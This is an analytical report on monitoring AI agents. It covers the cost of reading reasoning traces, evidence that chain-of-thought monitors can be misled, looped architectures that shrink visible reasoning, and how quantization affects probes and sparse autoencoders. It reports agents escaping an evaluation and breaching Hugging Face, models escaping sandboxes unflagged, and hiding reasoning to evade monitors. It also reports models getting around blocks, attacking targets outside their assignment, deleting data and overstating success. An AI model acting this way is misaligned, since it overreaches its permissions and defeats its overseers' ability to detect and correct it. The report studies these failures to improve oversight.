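A monitor model may be able to read every trace. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, reading all 30 million tokens of long traces once would cost $240 a day, a fifth of the cost of writing them, excluding the monitor's own output. A developer willing to pay that doesn't need shorter traces to reach full coverage, though shorter traces would still save money.

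A human reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about nine minutes for a 3,000-token trace, which is roughly 2,250 words. In eight hours, the reviewer could read about 53 such traces, or 160 of the short ones, out of the day's 10,000. However, people mostly see cases that a monitor has already flagged, and for those they may well want the detail that length training removed.

OpenAI's own arrangements fall between these two. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announces misalignment monitoring for all external use of that model with tools, "with significant compute cost". Such monitoring doesn't necessarily involve a reviewing model reading every trace. For much of the activity inside the company, the reviewer sees only what the probes flag and the random 5 per cent sample of the rest. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that the company uses the sample because it is still assessing whether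 the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If whole records were a third as long, the same money would pay for a 15 per cent sample. With the invented detection rates above, the reviewer would catch 9 per cent of the violations that the probes missed, up from 4 per cent.

The share of traces that are read can matter more than what the traces contain. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, so none of the traces were read. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour, they raised an alert at a point in the record about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The failure was in which workloads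 OpenAI monitored, so shorter traces alone would not have fixed it.

### A monitor that did worse with the reasoning

In a test by AISI, a longer trace made violations harder to spot, contrary to what the example has assumed so far. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning.

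In the model's terms, the detection rate fell from 81 to 49 per cent while the amount of reading rose. On these figures, reviewers detect less with the fuller record than with the shorter one at every budget.

It is hard to judge how far the result generalises because, according to Exame, OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records in the comparison nor a reason for the monitor's decline. If each condition had about 40 records, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the 32-point gap would run from roughly 12 to 52 points. With 400 records each, it would run from 26 to 38. Miss rates are also hard to interpret without false alarm rates, since a monitor that flags less often overall will miss more violations but wrongly flag fewer innocent agents.

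One possible cause, according to AISI, is that models from the same family may share blind spots. AISI could have tested this with a monitor from another developer, but OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Exame also raises the possibility that a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to excuse an action it should have investigated. If so, shortening the reasoning helps only when it removes the justification and keeps the disclosure. Training for shorter reasoning can do the reverse, as it did in the case of the 15-year-old surgical patient.

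Other research finds that reasoning can mislead a monitor. A Science News article, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), covers work suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In such cases, a monitor has little other evidence to use if the reasoning is unreliable. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) found that access to reasoning substantially improved detection in ordinary runs, but that detection fell sharply when the reasoning was misleading.

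### What reasoning exposes that actions do not

Most of the contrary evidence comes from comparisons in which the model was not trying to mislead anyone. In 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. Exame also mentions research at the machine learning conference ICML in which reading the reasoning revealed problems missed by a monitor that saw only actions.

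*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and checked whether the reasoning and the final answer acknowledged them. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer left it out 55.4 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who read only the answers would miss those acknowledgements. Only 0.5 per cent of cases had an acknowledgement in the answer but not in the reasoning. Reading both still has limits, because neither acknowledged the hint in 11.8 per cent of influenced cases.

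An agent's actions usually reveal more than a final answer does, so these figures don't carry over directly to the comparison of 19 and 51 per cent. But monitors that read only actions are also having more trouble. In another AISI test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The test doesn't show how many of the other escapes a monitor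 that read the reasoning would have caught.

Real incidents give some support to reading everything. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluator METR, Rein (2026) observes that recent cases were much easier to notice because they left so much evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other records. But when AISI examined cheating in cybersecurity tests, some models had written barely any reasoning for the step that a monitor flagged. Models determine how much reasoning to show for a given action, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) explains. A trace with so little reasoning is very quick to read, but the reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

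Longer reasoning may also be more reliable evidence, because models have less control over it. In a study covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, models told to change what their reasoning contained, for instance by avoiding a certain word, succeeded less often as the reasoning got longer. Success rates have since risen. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Training a model to be brief could therefore shorten its traces to the lengths it can control best. This is an inference from tests with explicit instructions, and it may not hold for models that learned brevity through a length penalty.

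### Shorter traces or selective reading

A developer can reduce how much a monitor reads without making the model write less. In the AISI comparison, the monitor that saw only actions had less to read, while the agent's reasoning stayed as long as before. A company could run an inexpensive check on actions, store the whole trace, and send it to a second reviewer when something looks wrong. An investigator could also read the trace months later, but it would not contain a disclosure that length training had removed.

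Selective reading depends on the first check to flag the cases that need a closer look. If that check covers only actions, it will miss a violation that appears only in the reasoning, which can be caught only by reading a random sample of full traces. When traces are shorter, reviewers can read a larger sample in the same time.

The case for shorter reasoning is therefore strongest when reviewers can read only a small share of the traces, when reasoning takes up most of each record, and when training mainly removes repetition and abandoned calculations. Anwar and colleagues point out that developers can't assume training will remove mainly that kind of text. When a monitor can already read everything, shortening the reasoning improves detection only if the removed text was distracting or misleading the monitor. AISI's result suggests this is possible, but it came from removing all the reasoning,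 so it provides little evidence about a moderate cut.

The length-training experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues scored the quality of traces. Those scores are relevant to the detection rate but don't account for coverage, so they don't measure the reviewer's gain directly. A direct test would have one monitor review an agent's original and compressed versions with the same token budget, and would count the violations caught and the false alarms at several budgets. It should also test selective reading of the original agent's traces, because a developer could choose that instead of length training.

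## Reasoning that happens inside the network

Recurrent depth lets a model work out more before it writes anything, so its written reasoning may shrink even without a length penalty or any other reward for brevity in training. The case with the most public evidence is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Its reasoning text gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did, and researchers disagree about whether recurrent depth is the reason.

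### One block of layers, several passes

In an ordinary transformer, the long list of numbers that represents a token, called its hidden state, goes through every layer once. Recurrent depth adds a return trip:

1. The network turns the latest token into a hidden state.
2. A block of layers processes the hidden state, drawing on what the network has stored about earlier tokens.
3. The result goes back to the first layer of the block, and the same layers process it again with the same parameters.
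4. After a set number of passes, an output layer turns the result into probabilities and the software picks a token.

Only the last step adds anything to the text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give a formula for how many layers the hidden state goes through on the way:

effective depth = fixed layers + passes × looped layers

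Fixed layers are the layers outside the loop, which run once. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has no fixed layers. It runs all 48 of its layers four times, so its effective depth is 192.

To see what this saves, suppose that every layer has 400 million parameters (an invented figure) and compare three models:

| | 25 layers, one pass | 25 layers, four passes | 100 layers, one pass |
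|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 10 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Memory for them at 16 bits | 20 GB | 20 GB | 80 GB |
| Effective depth | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic operations per token | 20 billion | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Text written per run | 1 token | 1 token | 1 token |

Running 25 layers four times takes as much arithmetic as running 100 layers once, but a quarter of the memory. It usually isn't faster per token, because the chip has to read the 25 layers again on every pass. The 25-layer model is also unlikely to match the 100-layer model's ability, because every pass uses the same parameters.

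In both cases, an overseer sees only one token for every 100 layers of processing, compared with one for every 25 layers when the 25-layer model is run once per token. Suppose a calculation has 300 steps, each of which takes one layer and needs the result of the step before. When run once per token, the 25-layer model needs at least 12 runs, so at least 11 tokens appear before the answer. The other two models need only three runs, so as few as two tokens appear before the answer.

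Korbak and colleagues' structural argument for reading the chain of thought relied on this kind of limit. A loop lets late results return to the early layers without becoming text, but only until the final pass. Recurrent depth therefore raises the limit on how much work can stay out of the text but doesn't remove it. It seems more worrying that a developer can easily raise the limit again, because extra passes over the same layers add no parameters, while extra layers need more parameters and the memory to hold them. In some models, including Ouro, users can change the number of passes after training.

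### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, and used Sol as the monitor. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths when it was given only the reasoning, and at most output lengths when it was given the reasoning and actions together. It did better on Astra when it was given only the actions and final outputs.

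Most of the fall occurred because Astra's traces were short. At medium effort, they were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In three of the test settings, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length.

It stayed open in two settings. One added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces looked independent of it. The compressed models had similarly followed a medical cue without mentioning it. Oddly, Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the answers could learn something that the reasoning left out. OpenAI counts this as a real improvement, but some of Astra's other gains under action-only monitoring came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

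Astra's wording was also vaguer in places. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as bypassing the constraint. AISI also tested Astra and found its reasoning more compressed than Sol's. People could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but it had more phrases with no clear meaning than Sol's did.

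The other large change is in how well the model controls its own reasoning text. At similar trace lengths, Astra followed instructions about its trace in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In AISI's version of the test, the figures were 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra's reasoning trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. A monitor would learn nothing from that trace about how the model reached the answer. Astra also succeeded more often than Sol when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks the risk lies mostly in tasks that the model can complete without written reasoning.

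The benefit to customers should be quicker answers. A task that needs fewer tokens finishes sooner, provided that each token doesn't take much longer to produce. In the example above, four passes make each token take about four times as long as one pass, so the looped model would have to use fewer than a quarter of the tokens to be faster than the same layers run once. A model that loops only a few of its layers slows down much less, and can be faster overall with a modest reduction in tokens.

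### Fewer flags with less to see

OpenAI also presents Astra as better behaved than Sol. Using its method of continuing recorded conversations, it had each model write a new last turn for 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. A monitor graded the results for misalignment and flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at severity 3 or above, on a scale that ends at 4. Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

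Chance is an unlikely explanation. If both models had the same underlying flag rate, each would receive about 54 of the 107 flags, and 34 is nearly four standard deviations below that.

A change in visibility is harder to rule out, because OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the model's chain of thought. The number of flags depends on how many violations occur and on what share of them the monitor detects:

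flags = violations × detection rate

Suppose the monitor detects 80 per cent of Sol's serious violations. Its 73 flags then imply about 91 violations. If the monitor also detected 80 per cent of Astra's, Astra would have committed about 43, which is 53 per cent fewer than Sol. If detection dropped to 60 per cent on Astra, the true number would be about 57, or 38 per cent fewer. Detection would have to drop to about 37 per cent for Astra to be no better than Sol. We can't tell from the flags alone which case is closest to the truth.

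I doubt detection of the most serious cases fell that far. Deleting data or switching off a safeguard leaves a command in the record, and OpenAI found that monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra. Detection of minor violations may have fallen more. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46 to 13.62 per cent of tasks, and these violations often involve the model overstating its success or confidence. To spot this, a monitor may need to know what the model had worked out before it reported to the user, and a sparse trace may not contain that.

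*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, argues that the drop in monitorability undermines the results OpenAI got by reading Astra's reasoning, but not those from its behaviour. The behavioural results are fairly strong. OpenAI built two of the tests after training Astra. In one, the software had just blocked a command. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of runs and Astra never did. In the other, models met a warning or an access restriction, and the share of runs in which they looked for a way past it fell from 64 to 19 per cent. In simulated office work, unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases fell from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent when models had the standard instructions about asking for permission.

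But not every behavioural test favours Astra. AISI ran simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether models would attack targets outside their assignment. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. The behaviour became much rarer when the instructions stated the limits more explicitly.

The models may also have behaved better because they recognised a test. In the Codex simulation, 9.6 per cent of Astra's traces showed awareness of being evaluated, against 2.8 per cent of Sol's. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's trace showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. But this filter also relies on the trace, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to reveal such awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's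 samples at a high effort setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

Astra probably behaves better than Sol on ordinary office and coding work. The main evidence is the tests that scored what it did. The monitor also raised half as many flags for Astra, which adds a little support. It would add more if people had reviewed a random sample of unflagged runs from both models, checking the actions and the state of the files afterwards, to estimate how much the monitor missed.

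### Did the loops cause it?

The dispute began just before the release, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) described the worry that part of the model's reasoning would no longer appear in natural language, where people could check it. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information described a design similar to one by Geiping and colleagues that loops only some of the middle layers.

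Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. On this view, the depth of computation behind each token is what matters, and an overseer learns little from the presence of a loop alone. A 100-layer model that ran ten of its layers twice would have an effective depth of 90 + 2 × 10 = 110, only a tenth more, while running all its layers four times would bring the depth to 400.

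In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, but attributes this to other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) lets them do more without writing anything down.

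Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that reusing layers in a loop adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and that people are wrong to think it suppresses written reasoning. A model with more of this computation may need fewer intermediate steps in text, but so would a larger model. Raschka gives the example of moving from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger Sol. Astra was a large step up in ability, and Raschka notes that it scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around logic puzzles, where Sol scored 7.8.

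AISI has the most direct measurement of what a model can do without text. It gives models competition maths problems and makes them answer immediately, with no written working. It rates each problem by the time a strong student would need to solve it, then finds the difficulty at which the model gets half the answers right. In September, AISI put Astra at 30.9 minutes and Sol at 3.6. In its December 2026 report, it put Astra at about 40 minutes and every model it had tested before at 6 or less, according to 凤凰网. These times are estimates of difficulty for a student, and Astra itself answers far more quickly. AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Taylor and colleagues, summarising the evidence in the December report, write that some properties that monitors depend on are weakening faster than the team expected.

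Such a large jump is hard to explain as ordinary progress. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general ability should have brought it to between 5 and 9 minutes, and concludes that something else must have changed. It adds that one trend has reversed. OpenAI's earlier research found that models' control over their reasoning text rose somewhat with size but fell quickly with further training after pretraining, whereas Astra's rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says in the system card that it is still investigating why, and that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise. That statement doesn't address whether the loops helped Astra solve problems without text.

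However, AISI's test can't distinguish between these explanations. Looping would help a model on this kind of problem because all the passes happen before the model produces its first token, but more layers or better pretraining would also help. Astra changed in several of these ways at once.

OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, covers more models, from GPT-5 to Astra. It found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which fits both Pachocki's explanation and Raschka's. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study also attributes the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, a broader list of causes than OpenAI's researchers gave in September. The study also found that models with more control over their reasoning were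 not always better at evading monitors, so the rise to 60.9 per cent is an indirect sign of risk.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is a much smaller study by Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois, who did not take part in the OpenAI study. They used two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and changed only the number of passes, from the usual four to six and then eight. In most tasks, they gave the model the correct answer as if it were the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the trace relied on it openly. When prompts asked the model to conceal what it had used, more passes lowered monitorability on three of the eight tasks and left it fairly stable on the other five. Changes in accuracy or trace length did not fully explain the declines.

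They then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were harder to monitor in general. This supports Raschka, but the evidence is limited because the models also differed in training data and method, and all the looped ones were far smaller than Astra. The experiment with six and eight passes also ran the Ouro models beyond their default of four.

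Raschka's argument explains Astra's short traces well, since a model that needs less scratch work writes less. When OpenAI compared longer traces, much of the gap disappeared. The argument doesn't explain why Astra left out the patient's opinion on the health questions, where it wrote plenty, and recurrent depth isn't an obvious explanation either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found similar omissions in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Even on a difficult diagnosis task that the models could not do without written reasoning, their traces almost never acknowledged the patient's sex, which strongly affected their answers.

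I think greater ability caused most of the damage and looping added an unknown amount. OpenAI could narrow this down by testing Astra with fewer passes, if the design allows it, or by training two otherwise identical models, one with the loop and one without. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, an article in Understanding AI, adds some reason to want those results made public. It reports that three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October had been raising concerns that the company might be giving models a new capacity to conceal their thinking. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns.

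If Raschka is right, a ban on recurrent depth would protect written reasoning only for a while, because a developer could reach the same hidden depth with ordinary layers and more memory. A limit would have to apply to effective depth or, better, to what the model can solve without text, which AISI already measures.

### Reading activations instead

Researchers can still examine computation inside the network, because each pass ends with a hidden state. In principle, they could apply the output layer after every pass to see which word the model would have produced at that point. They could also use a probe to check the hidden state for signs of deception.

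Saving all these states would take a lot of storage. If a hidden state has 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, four passes produce 64 kilobytes for every token, while the token itself takes a few bytes. But a developer that keeps the full text and the exact model can usually recompute the activations, at least approximately, by running the text through the network again. A sentence of reasoning that was never written can't be recovered this way. In this respect, moving reasoning inside the network leaves evidence that can be recovered, though nobody can yet read it fully.

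The difficulty lies in knowing what to look for. A probe covers only the property it was trained on, whereas a reader of plain text can notice something nobody expected. For instance, when OpenAI read a sample of Sol's reasoning from difficult cybersecurity tasks, it found that 43 per cent of the runs included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them. To catch this with a probe, researchers would have needed to think of the possibility first and collect examples. (In Astra the figure was under 4 per cent, and this, too, may partly reflect a model that writes less.)

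Probes may also depend on the chain of thought they would replace. Researchers often need to know what a model was doing before they can label its activations, and reading its chain of thought is one of the easier ways to find out. As the chain of thought becomes less informative, reliable labels become harder to get. Anwar and colleagues trained undamaged models to write more informative reasoning. On three benchmarks, both monitors that read the text and probes that read the activations became better at predicting safety-relevant behaviour, probably because a model that writes out its reasons also has to represent them clearly inside. If so, a model that stops writing them out could become harder to read by either method.

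OpenAI plans to use both kinds of evidence together. Pachocki wants to train monitors that have direct access to a network's internals, and also mentions confessions, in which a model separately reports whether it broke its instructions. *Astra is hard to monitor* claimed that the company had no promising backup and used no tools of this kind. That is no longer accurate, if it was at the time, because OpenAI's monitoring now starts with activation probes, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* confirms. Once a probe flags something suspicious, the monitoring still relies heavily on the text.

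Probes could take over some of the monitoring, especially the search for kinds of misconduct that overseers already know about. To measure how much, a developer could start with violations that a text monitor reliably catches when the model reasons in writing. The developer could then have the model commit the same violations without written reasoning and count how many the probes detect at the same false-alarm rate.

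## Quantization and the tools that read a model's internals

Quantization rounds a model's weights (the parameters that multiply the inputs to each layer), which slightly changes the activations that probes and sparse autoencoders were trained to read. A tool fitted on the original model will still work on the quantized copy if these changes are small compared with the signal it reads. In experiments on small open models, this was usually true of probes but much less so of individual sparse autoencoder features.

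### Rounding a few weights

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, gives each row of weights a step size and replaces every weight with the closest whole number of steps. With b bits:

step = largest absolute weight in the row / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The divisor is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. Take a row of four weights, the largest of which is 0.70. At 4 bits, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, so every weight becomes a multiple of 0.1:

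| Original weight | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0.7 |
| −0.26 | −0.2591 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 0.1213 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.0386 | 0.0 |

The computer saves memory by storing the 4-bit row as the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0, plus one step size. The smallest weight has been rounded to zero. One unusually large weight can do the same to the other weights in its row. If the first weight were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero. In practice, developers use methods that limit this damage. LLM.int8(), for instance, handles unusually large values separately, and NF4, a common 4-bit format, spaces its levels to suit the bell-shaped distribution of most weights.

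A layer multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the results. With inputs of 1, −2, 0.5 and 3, the original row gives 1.40, the 8-bit row 1.394 and the 4-bit row 1.35. If all four inputs are 1, the original row gives 0.60 and the 4-bit row 0.50, so the 4-bit error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The error therefore depends on the text the model is processing. The next layer receives these slightly wrong values and adds its own rounding errors.

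Suppose a simple probe reads only this one value and flags anything above 1.38. On the first set of inputs, it would flag the original and the 8-bit copy but miss the 4-bit copy. A real probe adds up thousands of values, so many of the errors cancel. A sparse autoencoder computes each feature from a similar sum, but it sets the feature to zero if the sum is below a threshold. If the sum is barely above the threshold, a tiny change in the activations can therefore set the feature to zero.

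### Features blur before they break

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how many features change in this way. Duan ran the same text through an original model and a rounded copy, and applied the SAE trained on the original to both. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two models across hundreds of thousands of tokens. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise and fall exactly together. Duan counted a feature as having survived if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

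The two models were the tiny Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The table also shows the change in Gemma's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Bits | Perplexity (Gemma) | Survived (Gemma) | Degraded (Gemma) | Damaged (Gemma) | Survived (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
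| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

A developer who checked only perplexity would conclude that the 7-bit copy of Gemma was better than the original, even though almost a fifth of its active features had degraded. When Duan measured perplexity with more context, the 6-bit copy also scored better than the original, by 3.5 per cent, though only about half its features survived.

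It's odd that rounding would improve a model. Duan found the 7-bit improvement in five separate samples of text, so it probably isn't chance, and suggests that the rounding may act as mild regularisation. The main test also cut the text into short blocks, so even the original Gemma predicted it badly. Whatever the cause of the improvement, perplexity was a poor guide to the features.

The survival rates depend on the cutoff and, even more, on the layer. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival would be 80 per cent with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44 per cent with a cutoff of 0.95. The Pythia figures in the table come from layer 4, but at layer 2, 99.95 per cent of active features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7 per cent survived 5-bit. One likely reason for the higher survival is that fewer rounded layers come before layer 2, so less error has built up. Duan takes the layer 2 result as confirmation of the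 general pattern, but that seems too strong given how few features were lost there.

Plain round-to-nearest is also harsher than the 4-bit methods in common use. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong post, applied one of those methods, NF4, to the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose by 2.0 and 2.7 per cent. It rose by about 6 per cent in Duan's 4-bit Gemma. The models and texts differ, but a typical 4-bit copy may well keep more than 12 per cent of its features.

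The same post was much more optimistic about SAEs. It measured how much of an activation vector is lost when the SAE breaks it into features and then rebuilds it. Quantizing to 4 bits raised the loss from 0.35 to 0.38 per cent on the smaller model and from 0.42 to 0.44 per cent on the larger one.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. Suppose the SAE describes an activation in the original model as 10 units of feature A and 1 unit of feature B, and the same activation in the copy as 10.1 units of A and 0.4 of B. The SAE may reconstruct both vectors almost perfectly, because A dominates them. But B is less than half as strong in the copy, so a researcher who relies on B would get a different reading. The post makes a similar point, that good reconstruction is necessary for identifying features but doesn't prove that the SAE identifies them correctly.

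Counts over the whole network can also hide changes of this kind. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found about the same number of neurons that stay close to zero in models quantized to 4 and 8 bits as in the original models, and no drastic change overall. That number could stay constant even if many of the active neurons shifted.

### Which features fail

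Features that activate weakly are the first to fail under quantization. Duan ranked Gemma's features by their highest activation in the original model and found that only 5 per cent of the bottom quarter survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92 per cent of the top quarter. On Pythia, the figures were 13 and 96 per cent.

A simple model of noise explains why. If rounding adds random error that is unrelated to the feature, then:

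correlation = 1 / √(1 + (noise / signal)²)

Here, signal is how much the feature normally varies and noise is how much the rounding error varies. When the signal is ten times the noise, the correlation is 0.995 and the feature easily survives. When the signal is one and a half times the noise, the correlation is 0.83 and the feature counts as degraded. The correlation falls to the cutoff of 0.9 when the noise is about 48 per cent of the signal.

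This makes failures easy to predict. Duan predicted which features would survive quantization from four statistics of the original model, such as how often and how strongly a feature fires. The predictions had an AUC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen feature that survives scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An overseer could use such a predictor to list the features likely to fail before anyone quantizes the model.

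Duan found that rarer features were less fragile after accounting for strength, which would be reassuring if the features for dangerous behaviour seldom fire. However, the study excluded any feature that fired on 0.1 per cent of tokens or fewer, which removed more than half of the 16,384 features in Gemma's SAE. The text came from Wikipedia, so features for deception or sabotage would have had few occasions to fire. The result is therefore weak evidence about the features overseers would care about most.

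Duan also compared rounding with pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Duan removed the smallest weights, about 16 to 18 per cent of the total, until perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copy. The two methods damaged largely the same features. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86 per cent on Pythia and 79 per cent on Gemma failed under both. On Gemma, 61 per cent of features failed with pruning, compared with 49 per cent with rounding.

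This overlap makes older work on pruning relevant. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with a method that considers both the size of each weight and the strength of its input. They compared the original SAE with one trained from scratch on the pruned model. In Gemma's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, the original SAE explained 86.7 per cent of the variation in the pruned model's activations and the new one explained 88.3 per cent. The gap was wider for the output of the feed-forward layers, where the original explained 63 per cent and the new one 75 per cent.

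Gupte and colleagues also tested whether changing one fact through an SAE, such as a city's country, left other facts unchanged. In the residual stream, the original SAE scored better on three kinds of fact and the new one on the other three. In the feed-forward layers, the original scored better on all six, sometimes by a wide margin. Removing a quarter of the SAE's own weights hardly affected its reconstructions, so they suggest pruning the original SAE instead of training a new one, which takes a lot of compute.

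Gupte and colleagues' results are compatible with Duan's because the two studies measured different things. Gupte and colleagues tested whether the old SAE is still useful on the smaller model, and it mostly was. They did not check whether each feature fires on the same tokens as before, which is what Duan measured. A researcher can probably keep the SAE, but shouldn't assume that a feature identified in the original model behaves the same way in the smaller one. Gupte and colleagues left quantization to future work, so the case for extending their pruning results to it rests mainly on the overlap that Duan found.

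### Probes survive quantization better than fine-tuning

In a second study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then altered the models but left the probes unchanged. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan placed them at six depths and trained five versions of each on different samples. Each combination of model, probe type, depth, sample and alteration was one test case.

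| Change to the model | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and NF4 | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

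GPTQ and AWQ are more careful methods of choosing the rounded weights than round-to-nearest. LoRA reduces the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. QLoRA does the same with the original weights quantized to 4 bits.

Quantization lowered a probe's score by at least 0.05 in 16 of the 840 cases and never left one below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. Fine-tuning was far more harmful, especially to the probes for personal information. Across all the alterations, those probes lost at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the refusal probes.

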